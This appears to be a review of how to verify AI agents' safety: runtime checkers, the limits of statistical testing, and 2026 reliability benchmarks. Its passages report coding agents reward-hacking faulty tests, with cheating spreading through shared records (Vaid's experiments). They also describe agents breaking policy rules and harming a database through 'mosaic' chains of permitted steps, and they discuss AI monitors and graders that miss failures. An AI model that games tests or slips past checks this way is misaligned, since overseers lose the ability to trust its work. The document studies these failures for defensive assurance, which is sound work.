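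Driving is harder to check than a tank, because the checker needs information about what is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace, a boundary that a conventional navigation system can enforce without any AI. Recognising pedestrians generally takes a learned system. If the checker uses the doer's picture of the road, it will miss 100% of the pedestrians missing from that picture, however carefully engineers have verified its rules about braking distance.

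In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted where she was going. A checker that relied on the same tracking would probably have approved the car's path. Designers can give the checker its own sensors, or a simpler model that treats every object as a box to avoid. Similarly, a check on a database agent can read the "test account" flag from the database instead of relying on the agent's statement that an account is a test.

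A checker's miss rate, *m*, is also difficult to measure. If the checker makes the car brake and nothing happens, analysts still have to work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Salako and Muhammad give an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions with two missed dangers and two false alarms. The checker was right 99.992% of the time, but *m* depends on how many of the proposals were dangerous. If only ten were, the checker missed 20% of them. Many logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind, and Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such logs can dangerously overstate reliability.

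### Rule-based checks on an airline agent

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a test of fixed limits on a language-model agent, using 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. The agent received the airline's policy as text, along with tools for changing bookings. These tools checked that a command was well formed but not that the policy allowed it, so they would carry out a cancellation that the policy prohibited.

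The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an older budget model, and tried each task five times. It succeeded in 29.6% of attempts, but in all five attempts on only four tasks (8.0%). Researchers call this second measure pass^5, where pass^*k* is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error, so an operator would have had no signal to try again.

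Reddy and colleagues then added four short programs, none of which used AI. Before any change to a booking, each program read the proposed command and the current database, and either allowed the command or rejected it with a reason. The four rules were:

- no cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken permit it
- no baggage change that contradicts the free allowance
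- no change to the number of passengers
- no change to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session

With the checks in place, the agent succeeded in 42.0% of attempts, and in all five attempts on 13 of the 50 tasks (26.0%). Fifteen further runs of each task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where a check rejected something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, partly because the agent could read the reason for a rejection and try something else. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers didn't replicate that result. Current models may break the rules less often than either model tested here.

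In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The cancellation check read the booking itself, so the customer's claims did not affect it.

That check accounted for nearly all the benefit, and all 161 of its rejections were correct. The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections, so engineers need to audit each check separately. The researchers also let a command through whenever a check crashed, to avoid blocking good commands. A critical system should usually block the command in that case.

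*m* is zero for a violation that a correctly written rule covers and one for a harmful action that no rule covers, so the overall *m* is the share of the agent's harmful actions that no rule covers. The experiment doesn't show how large that share would be on new tasks, because the researchers tested the checks on the same 50 tasks throughout. The agent still failed in 58% of attempts. On one task it kept getting the same rejection and never found a permitted alternative.

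### Where fixed limits run out

Harm can come from several steps that are each permitted. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) calls these "mosaic actions". A database agent that may delete at most 100 rows per command can still empty a table of 5,000 rows with 50 commands. A daily limit on deleted rows would prevent that, but it would not stop an agent from shortening how long the company keeps backups, waiting for the old ones to expire, and then dropping a table to free up space.

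Engineers can handle some of these cases by limiting the state of the system, as Simplex does, rather than individual commands. For example, the limit could require that a complete backup less than a day old always exists somewhere the agent can't change. The company could then recover most of its data whatever commands the agent ran. This works for lost data because someone can restore it, but it wouldn't help if the agent had emailed the data to a stranger.

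A limit also needs a safe fallback for when it intervenes. For many agents, blocking the command is enough. An aeroplane can't stop in the air the way a car can stop on the road, so Hobbs and colleagues describe backup plans that send it into a safe circle, which works only until the fuel runs out. Stopping can also be unsafe in some office work. If a limit stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's medication orders to a new system, some patients' orders may be in neither system. The hospital would have to make the move fully reversible at every point, or accept that no safe fallback exists and keep a person involved.

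Reddy and colleagues' method works only when a program can tell from the command and the current database whether a rule is met. A program can check whether an account carries a "test" flag, but not whether a customer's reason for a late cancellation is good enough. Fixed limits therefore cover less of an agent's job when more of it requires this kind of judgement.

### A second AI agent as the checker

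A second agent could apply rules that need judgement, and many developers would find it cheaper than asking a person. But both agents may fail in the same situations, because some are hard for any system to interpret. If each agent failed to prevent a given harm once in 10,000 demands, the harm would get through only once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the failure rates in this way simplistic.

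Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. They had separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, then had a computer compare the outputs. Butler and Finelli describe three versions that each fail once in a million runs. The programs run once a second for an hour, and the system fails if two of them fail on the same run. The chance of that is about 3 × (10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>2</sup> × 3,600, or roughly one in 93 million, if the versions fail independently. It could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't, so nearly all of the claimed reliability comes from assuming independence.

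John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separate versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. At that rate, two independent versions would fail together about once in two million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later experiments had similar results.

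Testing can easily miss the problem. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took that as proof that the versions fail independently would believe the system was over 300 times more reliable than it is.

Two agents built on the same model probably have more in common than two programs written by separate teams. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components often share design faults and favours backups that use a different kind of algorithm or sensor. By that reasoning, it is better to pair an agent with a program that reads the database than with another agent that reads the same prompt.

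*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments on coding agents, offers some encouraging evidence for AI checkers. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. In one experiment, an AI reviewer using the same model as the workers, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the submitted code and approved only one of 172 cheats. That is an *m* of 0.6%, although 7% of agents using this model cheated when they worked alone. Recognising a cheat may be easier than refraining from one. The result doesn't show what would happen if both agents misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

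However, the rejected cheats stayed in a record that other agents could read, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw one then cheated too. Adding a checker can therefore change *p*, so *p* × *m* can be misleading even when *m* is accurate. Here *p* was about 34%, roughly five times the rate for agents working alone, though the two figures come from different experiments. With a reviewer this good, approved cheats would still make up only about 0.2% of submissions, but a weaker reviewer would approve many more.

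In most of the experiments, the checker was a simple, deterministic program that accepted any code that passed the tests. Because one test was wrong, however, it rejected honest work and accepted cheats. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated. Of 68 lone agents who were merely told the acceptance rule, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who weren't told it and saw an empty record. A fixed limit with a wrong rule can therefore lead an agent to make the errors that the limit misses.

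These rates may not carry over to other work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Switching to a new agent seems to help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected work from the shared record would stop the spread.

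AI can also help with the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant of Simplex and proves that a system using it can stay safe even if nobody has verified its backup controller. The system checks each new backup plan before relying on it, and keeps the last plan that passed. In simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Similarly, one agent could propose a database migration and another could write the plan for undoing it. Before the migration starts, an ordinary program would test that plan on a copy of the database to confirm that it restores every record. A second agent can also review commands before they reach the fixed limit, much as a reactor's limitation system reduces how often its shutdown system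 has to act. The company can credit that agent with reducing interruptions, but its safety claim should depend on the part that engineers have verified.

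## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

Engineers can test every rule of a simple fixed limit, but they can only sample an agent's behavior. A company that wants to remove a human approval step will therefore probably cite a run of successes. A short calculation shows how long that run must be to support a given reliability claim, but agents tend to violate most of the calculation's assumptions.

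### What a clean record rules out

If an agent's probability of failure on demand is *p* and the demands are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a dangerous failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* clean runs, a tester can ask how large *p* could be before such a record would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of less than 5%, the largest failure rate that the record doesn't exclude is the solution of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05:

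*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not excluded at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
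| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the first row to criticise a common rule that lets an agent stop asking for permission after ten clean approvals. An agent that fails on a quarter of its tasks gets ten in a row right about 6% of the time. They calculate that the rule requires between a fifteenth and a third of the evidence needed to show that an agent meets the operator's own stated risk tolerance. The ten approvals also count as clean runs only if the reviewer would have noticed a bad command.

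The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% would pass a 299-run test about one time in twenty. The chance that a particular agent's rate is below 1% also depends on how good the agent was likely to be before testing, so it may not be 95%.

Short tests usually miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful output. A model that produces such output once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean result on a set of 313 prompts 73% of the time. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result on that set rules out only rates above 0.14%.

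It takes about 12,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails no more than once in 4,000 requests, the rate of the invented database agent. An agent that fails exactly that often has only a 5% chance of getting through all 12,000, so developers who aim only for the required rate will almost certainly fail the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would have to fail no more than about once in 114,000 requests, which is 28 times lower than the claimed rate.

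A reliability test can allow for failures, but it then needs more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control policies, gives the number of runs needed to show with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. The policy needs 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good raises the chance of accepting an agent that fails too often. If the developers change the agent after a failure, the count starts again.

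### Clean hours for each safety integrity level

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies the same calculation to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. Its figures are for the highest failure rate each level allows. The last column converts the hours to years.

| Level | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence | Clean hours in continuous use, 95% confidence | Years for a single copy |
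|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

At the plant with the flammable-liquid tank, the level controller had to stop at least nine in ten of the agent's bad pump settings. An engineer could show that it did by testing it on 30 bad settings and seeing it stop all of them, as long as they resembled the ones the agent chooses. The agent adjusts the pump all the time, so a SIL 1 claim about the agent would need 300,000 hours without a failure. A thousand copies running simulated plants could collect those hours in under two weeks, provided the simulations were realistic.

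IEC 61508 doesn't require anyone to demonstrate these rates for software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the software inherits a reliability requirement anyway. They think developers should routinely demonstrate that the software meets it, but knew of very few cases where anyone had done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

### Tests that would outlast the system

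Aircraft require much longer tests. Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed only one failure per billion ten-hour missions. On average, one copy would run for about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. Stopping at the first failure gives the shortest test of this kind, but also a very imprecise estimate. They add that developers of such expensive systems can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

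The requirement of 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a given critical system over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

Fixing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing when the reliability target is very high. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen to about 0.08% per input after six repairs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the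 ones that remain are harder to find and contribute less to the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command-and-control system, where the ratio of total testing time to the estimated average wait for the next failure rose from 22 after 40 failures to 70 after 130.

Butler and Finelli describe one exception, a system that has to act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. The average wait for a failure in testing is

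test time = time per test × demands per mission ÷ allowed probability of failure per mission

A system called on once a day receives an average of 0.42 demands in a ten-hour mission. If one failure is allowed per billion missions, the first should appear after about 417 million tests, which would take 1.32 years at 0.1 seconds each.

If each test of an agent takes ten minutes, 417 million tests take about 7,900 years one after another, or nine and a half months on 10,000 parallel copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets the target would take three times as many tests without a failure, or 1.25 billion, which would take 2.4 years on the same copies. A claim of at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 tasks needs only 30,000 failure-free tests at the same confidence, which a thousand copies could finish in five hours. A company can run many copies of an agent far more cheaply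 than an aircraft maker can build flight computers, so running the tests is a much smaller obstacle than it was for Butler and Finelli.

Testers can also try to estimate a rare failure in stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies this idea, which dates from 1951, to sequences of agent actions. Suppose the database agent can destroy data only by first misreading a request and then ignoring a warning from the database. If it misreads fewer than one request in 100, and ignores the warning after fewer than one misreading in 100, it destroys data less than once in 10,000 requests. About 370 clean tests of each stage would support that claim, compared with 30,000 clean tests without stages. But if the agent misreads no requests in the first 370 tests, the tester has to invent misreadings for the second stage. The estimate also doesn't cover data loss that happens in any other way.

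### The judge as the weak point

Someone or something has to judge whether each run succeeded. Butler and Finelli warned that this often makes a test take much longer than the run itself. If a person spends five minutes on each of 30,000 runs, the grading takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Grading 1.25 billion runs would take about 50,000 people a full year. Any company that tests on this scale will have to leave most of the grading to a program or another model.

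Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, when computers had become cheap enough to simulate very long tests. They warned that other doubts matter more in such long tests, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging results are completely trustworthy.

If a grader misses one in five dangerous failures at random, the reliability claim weakens only slightly, from one failure in 10,000 to one in 8,000. But a grader that checks only whether a table ends up with the expected contents will pass every run in which the agent gets the table right but also shortens the company's backup retention period. Running more tests with that grader will not show how often this happens.

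Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, trained a small model to judge from records of agents' work whether the agents had succeeded, and measured how much of the grading it could safely take over. With at most 10% of its automatic decisions allowed to be wrong, the model could handle about 30% of the grading for tool-use tasks and 59% for web tasks. These decisions were rejections, so the errors were good runs wrongly rejected, whereas the dangerous error for a record of failure-free tests is passing a bad run. Gan and colleagues focused on rejections because their data could support useful guarantees there. On one set of code-repair tasks, no judge was much use, because success depended on hidden tests whose results never appeared in the records.

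A company can test the grader with the same arithmetic. If engineers plant 299 harmful runs among good ones and the grader catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of failures like those. The planted runs should include wrong final answers and side effects such as changed backup settings and new user accounts.

### What makes a clean record misleading

The rule of three also requires that test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution isn't enough. They give the example of software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records might contain no such combination, because nobody regards maintenance as normal operation. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination would see regular failures despite the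 software's excellent record.

Testers may not even know all of a system's inputs. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. An agent depends on many things that its developers might forget to vary in tests, such as how full the disk is or whether another agent is editing the same table.

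A large test can also include few of the requests that cause most of the harm. In 12,000 random requests to the database agent, only about 120 are deletions. If all 120 go well, the agent could still fail on 2.5% of deletions. A tester who ran 3,000 deletions without a failure would know much more about how reliably the agent handles them. Zhao explains that testers can choose difficult cases more often and then weight the results by how common each case is in real use, as long as every kind of real request has some chance of appearing in the test.

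None of this covers an attacker, who can look for the request that makes the agent fail and send it repeatedly. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim, with its own evidence.

**Repeated runs of the same task.** Agent developers often give an agent the same task several times to see whether its behaviour varies. Those runs tend to succeed or fail together, because some tasks are much harder than others. If each task has *m* runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is *ρ*, the effective number of independent runs is approximately

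effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With five runs on each of 30 tasks and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 4.2 and the effective number of runs is about 36. If all 150 runs were clean, a tester who treated them as independent would claim a failure rate below 2%, when the evidence supports only a claim of about 8%. To learn more, the tester needs more tasks. More runs of the same tasks would hardly help, since even a thousand runs of each would keep the effective number below 38.

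A correlation of 0.8 is realistic, since Gan and colleagues found correlations between 0.25 and 0.81 in six of their seven data sets. The 520 records of command-line work in one set came from only 13 tasks and held about as much information as 30 independent records. On another set, the standard calculation let a model decide 98% of cases automatically and was supposed to ensure that it exceeded the error limit no more than 5% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of tasks from their data, the model exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time.

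A tester can't estimate this correlation from failure-free runs, because they don't show whether failures cluster. The estimate has to come from other tests in which agents did fail, and it may be wrong for dangerous failures if those cluster differently from ordinary ones.

Ten thousand copies of the same agent can provide 10,000 independent trials if each gets its own task, drawn at random from real use. The copies all have the same faults, but the copies that go into service will have them too.

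**Memory between tasks.** Ladkin's calculation requires the software to start each trial in a known state, or to behave as if it did. Many reactor protection systems satisfy this because they reset after every demand. An operating system usually doesn't. Ladkin describes a client who has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than three times what SIL 3 needs at 95% confidence. But a failure in one hour can result from something that happened many hours earlier, so the hours aren't independent trials. The shortest plausible trial is a full run from start-up to shutdown, including all the inputs, and the same sequence of inputs will almost never occur twice. Ladkin considers it nearly infeasible to establish the system's reliability this way.

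The same problem applies to an agent that keeps notes between tasks. If testers start every run with empty notes, their results describe only a newly deployed agent. After six months, the agent may have saved a mistaken note about which accounts are safe to delete, and may act on it every time.

A change to the agent's instructions, search tools, filters or permissions invalidates the old test record, just as a new model does. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can make a program worse, with no limit on how much worse. Statistical methods can carry some evidence over to a new version when there is good reason to think it is no worse than the old one. Such reasons are easier to find for a program with one changed line than for a retrained model. A company that relies on a test record should therefore keep the model version fixed and plan for another 30,000 tests whenever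 that version changes.

### Starting from partial beliefs

A system needs less failure-free testing if assessors already have good reasons to trust it. Bayesian statistics lets them use those reasons. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini show how little testing achieves without a strong prior. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure give the following chance of lasting another *t* hours:

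*t*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

An agent that has worked for three months without an incident then has an even chance of going another three months without one, and about a 9% chance of going another 30. The observer would need to see a billion incident-free hours before the agent had an even chance of completing another billion.

A developer's good reputation adds only a little. If a company has built *n* successful systems with the same method, and the observer started with no opinion of that method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. The formula also assumes that the new system is similar in kind to the earlier ones.

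A prior covers infinitely many possible failure rates, so it can easily include beliefs that nobody has grounds for. In conservative Bayesian inference, introduced by Bishop and colleagues in 2011, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. The method then uses the prior that is consistent with those beliefs and least favorable to the reliability claim.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example in which an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. The claim to support is weaker, that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. The worst prior puts the whole 75% on exactly one in 100,000, because a better system would have been even more likely to pass the tests. It puts the other 25% just above one in 10,000, because a system that is only slightly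 too unreliable is the hardest kind to expose. If *θ* is the 75%, *ε* is one in 100,000 and *b* is one in 10,000, the assessor's confidence in the claim after *n* clean tests is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

An assessor who starts out 75% confident reaches 95% after about 20,500 failure-free tests, compared with the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident would need about 57,000. For a reactor's protection system, the initial 75% might come from a simple design, a disciplined development process and mathematical proofs. The maker of a language-model agent would have difficulty justifying that much confidence, since nobody can trace the agent's behaviour to a specification.

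### When more clean tests weaken the claim

Salako and Zhao then allow for some doubt about whether the tests are independent. The assessor gives a probability that successes and failures come in clusters. The worst prior has the most extreme clustering, in which all the tests succeed or fail together. The entire record then gives no more evidence than a single trial, which a bad system would almost certainly pass.

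The table applies their method to the same assessor, first with no doubt about independence and then with a 1% doubt.

| Clean tests | Confidence with no doubt | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | Almost 100% | 91% |
| 500,000 | Almost 100% | 34% |

In the last column, confidence rises and then falls, although the system never fails a test. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about five times in 500,000 tests, so a clean record is odd even for a good system and makes it more likely that something is wrong with the tests. They might all be easy or leave out the inputs that cause trouble, or the grader might be missing failures.

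In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor who assumes that test results are independent can claim with 99% confidence, after 100,000 tests without a failure, that the system fails less than about once in 21,000 demands. But an assessor with a 0.35% doubt about that assumption can claim only that it fails less than once in ten demands.

A grader that never reports a certain kind of failure would produce exactly this record, so the result can't be dismissed as the product of an absurdly pessimistic prior, even though hardly anyone believes that 500,000 tests are worth only one. Planting failures to see whether the grader reports them is a better way to rule out this explanation than running another 100,000 ordinary tests. A few real failures can also help, because they show that the tests can detect failure. Confidence can then climb towards 100%, although each failure greatly increases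 the amount of testing required.

Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the system might have no faults, because that would explain why it never failed in testing. Salako and Zhao think a simple reactor protection system could be faultless, but they rule this out for driverless cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task. The same reasoning applies to a language-model agent with a broad job.

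A company may care less about the failure rate than about whether the agent will get through next year's work. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) finds the worst prior for that question, which differs from the worst prior for a claim about the rate. If the assessor who starts out 75% confident sees the system pass 30,000 independent tests, the paper's formula gives at least about an 88% chance that the next 10,000 demands all go well, leaving up to a 12% chance of a dangerous failure. The worst case is now a system that fails about once in 24,000 demands, because it could plausibly pass the tests and still fail fairly soon afterward.

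### A safety function, a vehicle and a language-model service

Zhao compares the decisions an assessor must make before doing any of this arithmetic. The decisions get harder from left to right, although the arithmetic is the same for each system.

| | Industrial safety function | Driverless vehicle | Language-model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one trial | One demand | A scenario, a trip or a distance | A task or conversation, often with several turns |
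| How to recognise a failure | Specification and plant logs | Reconstruction of events and expert review | Rules, people or models, which may disagree or share a bias |
| What links the trials | Little, if the system resets between demands | Shared routes, weather and software | Shared users, documents, memory and earlier turns |
| Operational profile | Demands at one plant | Roads, traffic and weather within set limits | Users, languages and requests that keep changing |
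| Changes that void the evidence | Software, hardware or plant | Software, maps or traffic | Model, instructions, search tools, filters or the judge |

Zhao suggests that a claim about a language-model service should name the users, the version, the kind of failure and the required confidence. In an invented example, a company is considering a billing assistant that can only give advice and can't change accounts. The company will accept it only if tests show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 2.9%, so the company shouldn't accept the assistant yet.

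For an agent, Zhao says assessors must also consider its tools and permissions, the state of its environment, when people intervene, and what it does along the way. An agent can do damage in an earlier step and still give the right final answer. Zhao leaves a full method for assessing agents to future research.

The limit to what testing can establish depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Readers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a universal limit, usually a probability of failure on demand of 10<sup>−4</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup>, but in 2011 they denied having proposed any such number. They recommended choosing designs that make good evidence easier to collect. For a database agent, this could mean a narrow range of requests, a fresh start for every task, a fixed model version, and an ordinary program that compares the whole database, including its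 settings, before and after each run. Assessing such an agent would be much more like assessing a safety function, and testing might support a claim of one dangerous failure in 10,000 tasks. If the same model had a broad job, a growing memory and automatic updates, it could pass just as many tests, but the results could support a far weaker claim.

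## Controlled tests of agent consistency and respect for permissions

Four benchmarks supply most of the evidence from 2026 on whether agents repeat their successes and stay within their permissions. Each has between 26 and 648 tasks, which is far too few to show that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 tasks, but enough to measure current failure rates because the agents failed often.

### Twelve measures of reliability

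Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control judge reliability and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics for agents.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
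| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change, or the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination), and a combined measure called the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps every rule set for the task, and how serious its violations are |

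The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, an agent uses a database of bookings to handle requests from a simulated airline customer. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

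Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero if the model had that setting. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each request, with data in unfamiliar formats, and with a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, on each tool call. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check the records for broken rules.

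If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

and its overall score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks five times each. It succeeds five times on the first, four times on the second, three times on the third and never on the fourth. Its scores are 1, 0.36, 0.04 and 1, so its outcome consistency is 0.60.

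The task that the agent always fails gets full marks, because the metric rewards repeatable behaviour, whether good or bad. This is partly reasonable, because a single test is enough to discover such a task, and the company can then avoid giving it to the agent. If the agent fails a task one time in five, a single test will probably miss the problem.

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity)

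where the worst violation in a task counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The group publishes its results in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has an entry for each model. According to the entry *GPT-5.5*, that model broke a rule in 6.4% of the airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score was 0.96. An agent that broke rules in only 3.8% of tasks, but always in the most serious way, would get the same score. A company that can absorb small refund errors but not a deleted database therefore has to look at the two factors separately.

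Rabanser and colleagues calculate their overall reliability score as the mean of three dimensions. They exclude the fourth, safety, because an average would hide rare disasters.

### What improved between 2024 and 2026

The table compares three models on the airline tasks, using the entry for GPT-5.5 and two others, *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2*.

| τ-bench result | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
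|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Tasks with a rule violation | 64.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Across both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 71.1% for GPT-5.5, and overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues call the gain in reliability over 24 months small, but the overall score understates progress because even poor agents score well on robustness. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.98 for robustness on the airline tasks because it failed four tasks in five, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Its overall score of 0.70 is not the probability that it will complete a task, so the separate measures are more useful.

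Consistency improved least. The rise from 0.76 to 0.83 on the 26 airline tasks amounts to only about two tasks changing from mixed results to the same result every time. In Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*, accuracy nearly doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, from 33.2% to 62.8%, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. A score of 0.60 means two runs of the same question ended differently at least a fifth of the time. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest consistency on GAIA, 0.84, because it got almost every question wrong, but three much more accurate models matched it.

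Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but often in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's consistency score was 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. The order may not matter when an agent is looking up facts, but it matters a great deal when the agent is making a backup and dropping a table.

**Predictability** improved in calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, but this may not help much. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet no one can use its confidence to decide which tasks to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 on the airline tasks means that, given one success and one failure, it had been more confident about the success 72% of the time. On GAIA, discrimination has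 hardly changed, from 0.73 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.76 for GPT-5.5, and the most accurate model scored only 0.57.

Rabanser and colleagues' results on τ-bench weigh against letting an agent act alone when it is confident and ask for approval when it isn't. For most models, keeping only the most confident runs worked no better than keeping runs at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The agents also stated their confidence after finishing, when they had already changed the bookings, so such a score could help a reviewer find suspicious work but couldn't prevent a bad command.

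Most agents coped well with timeouts and changed formats. Rewording the request caused more trouble on GAIA, where one of the more accurate models kept only 77% of its usual accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording matters less on the airline tasks because only a few sequences of commands are possible. On an open-ended question, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a completely different search.

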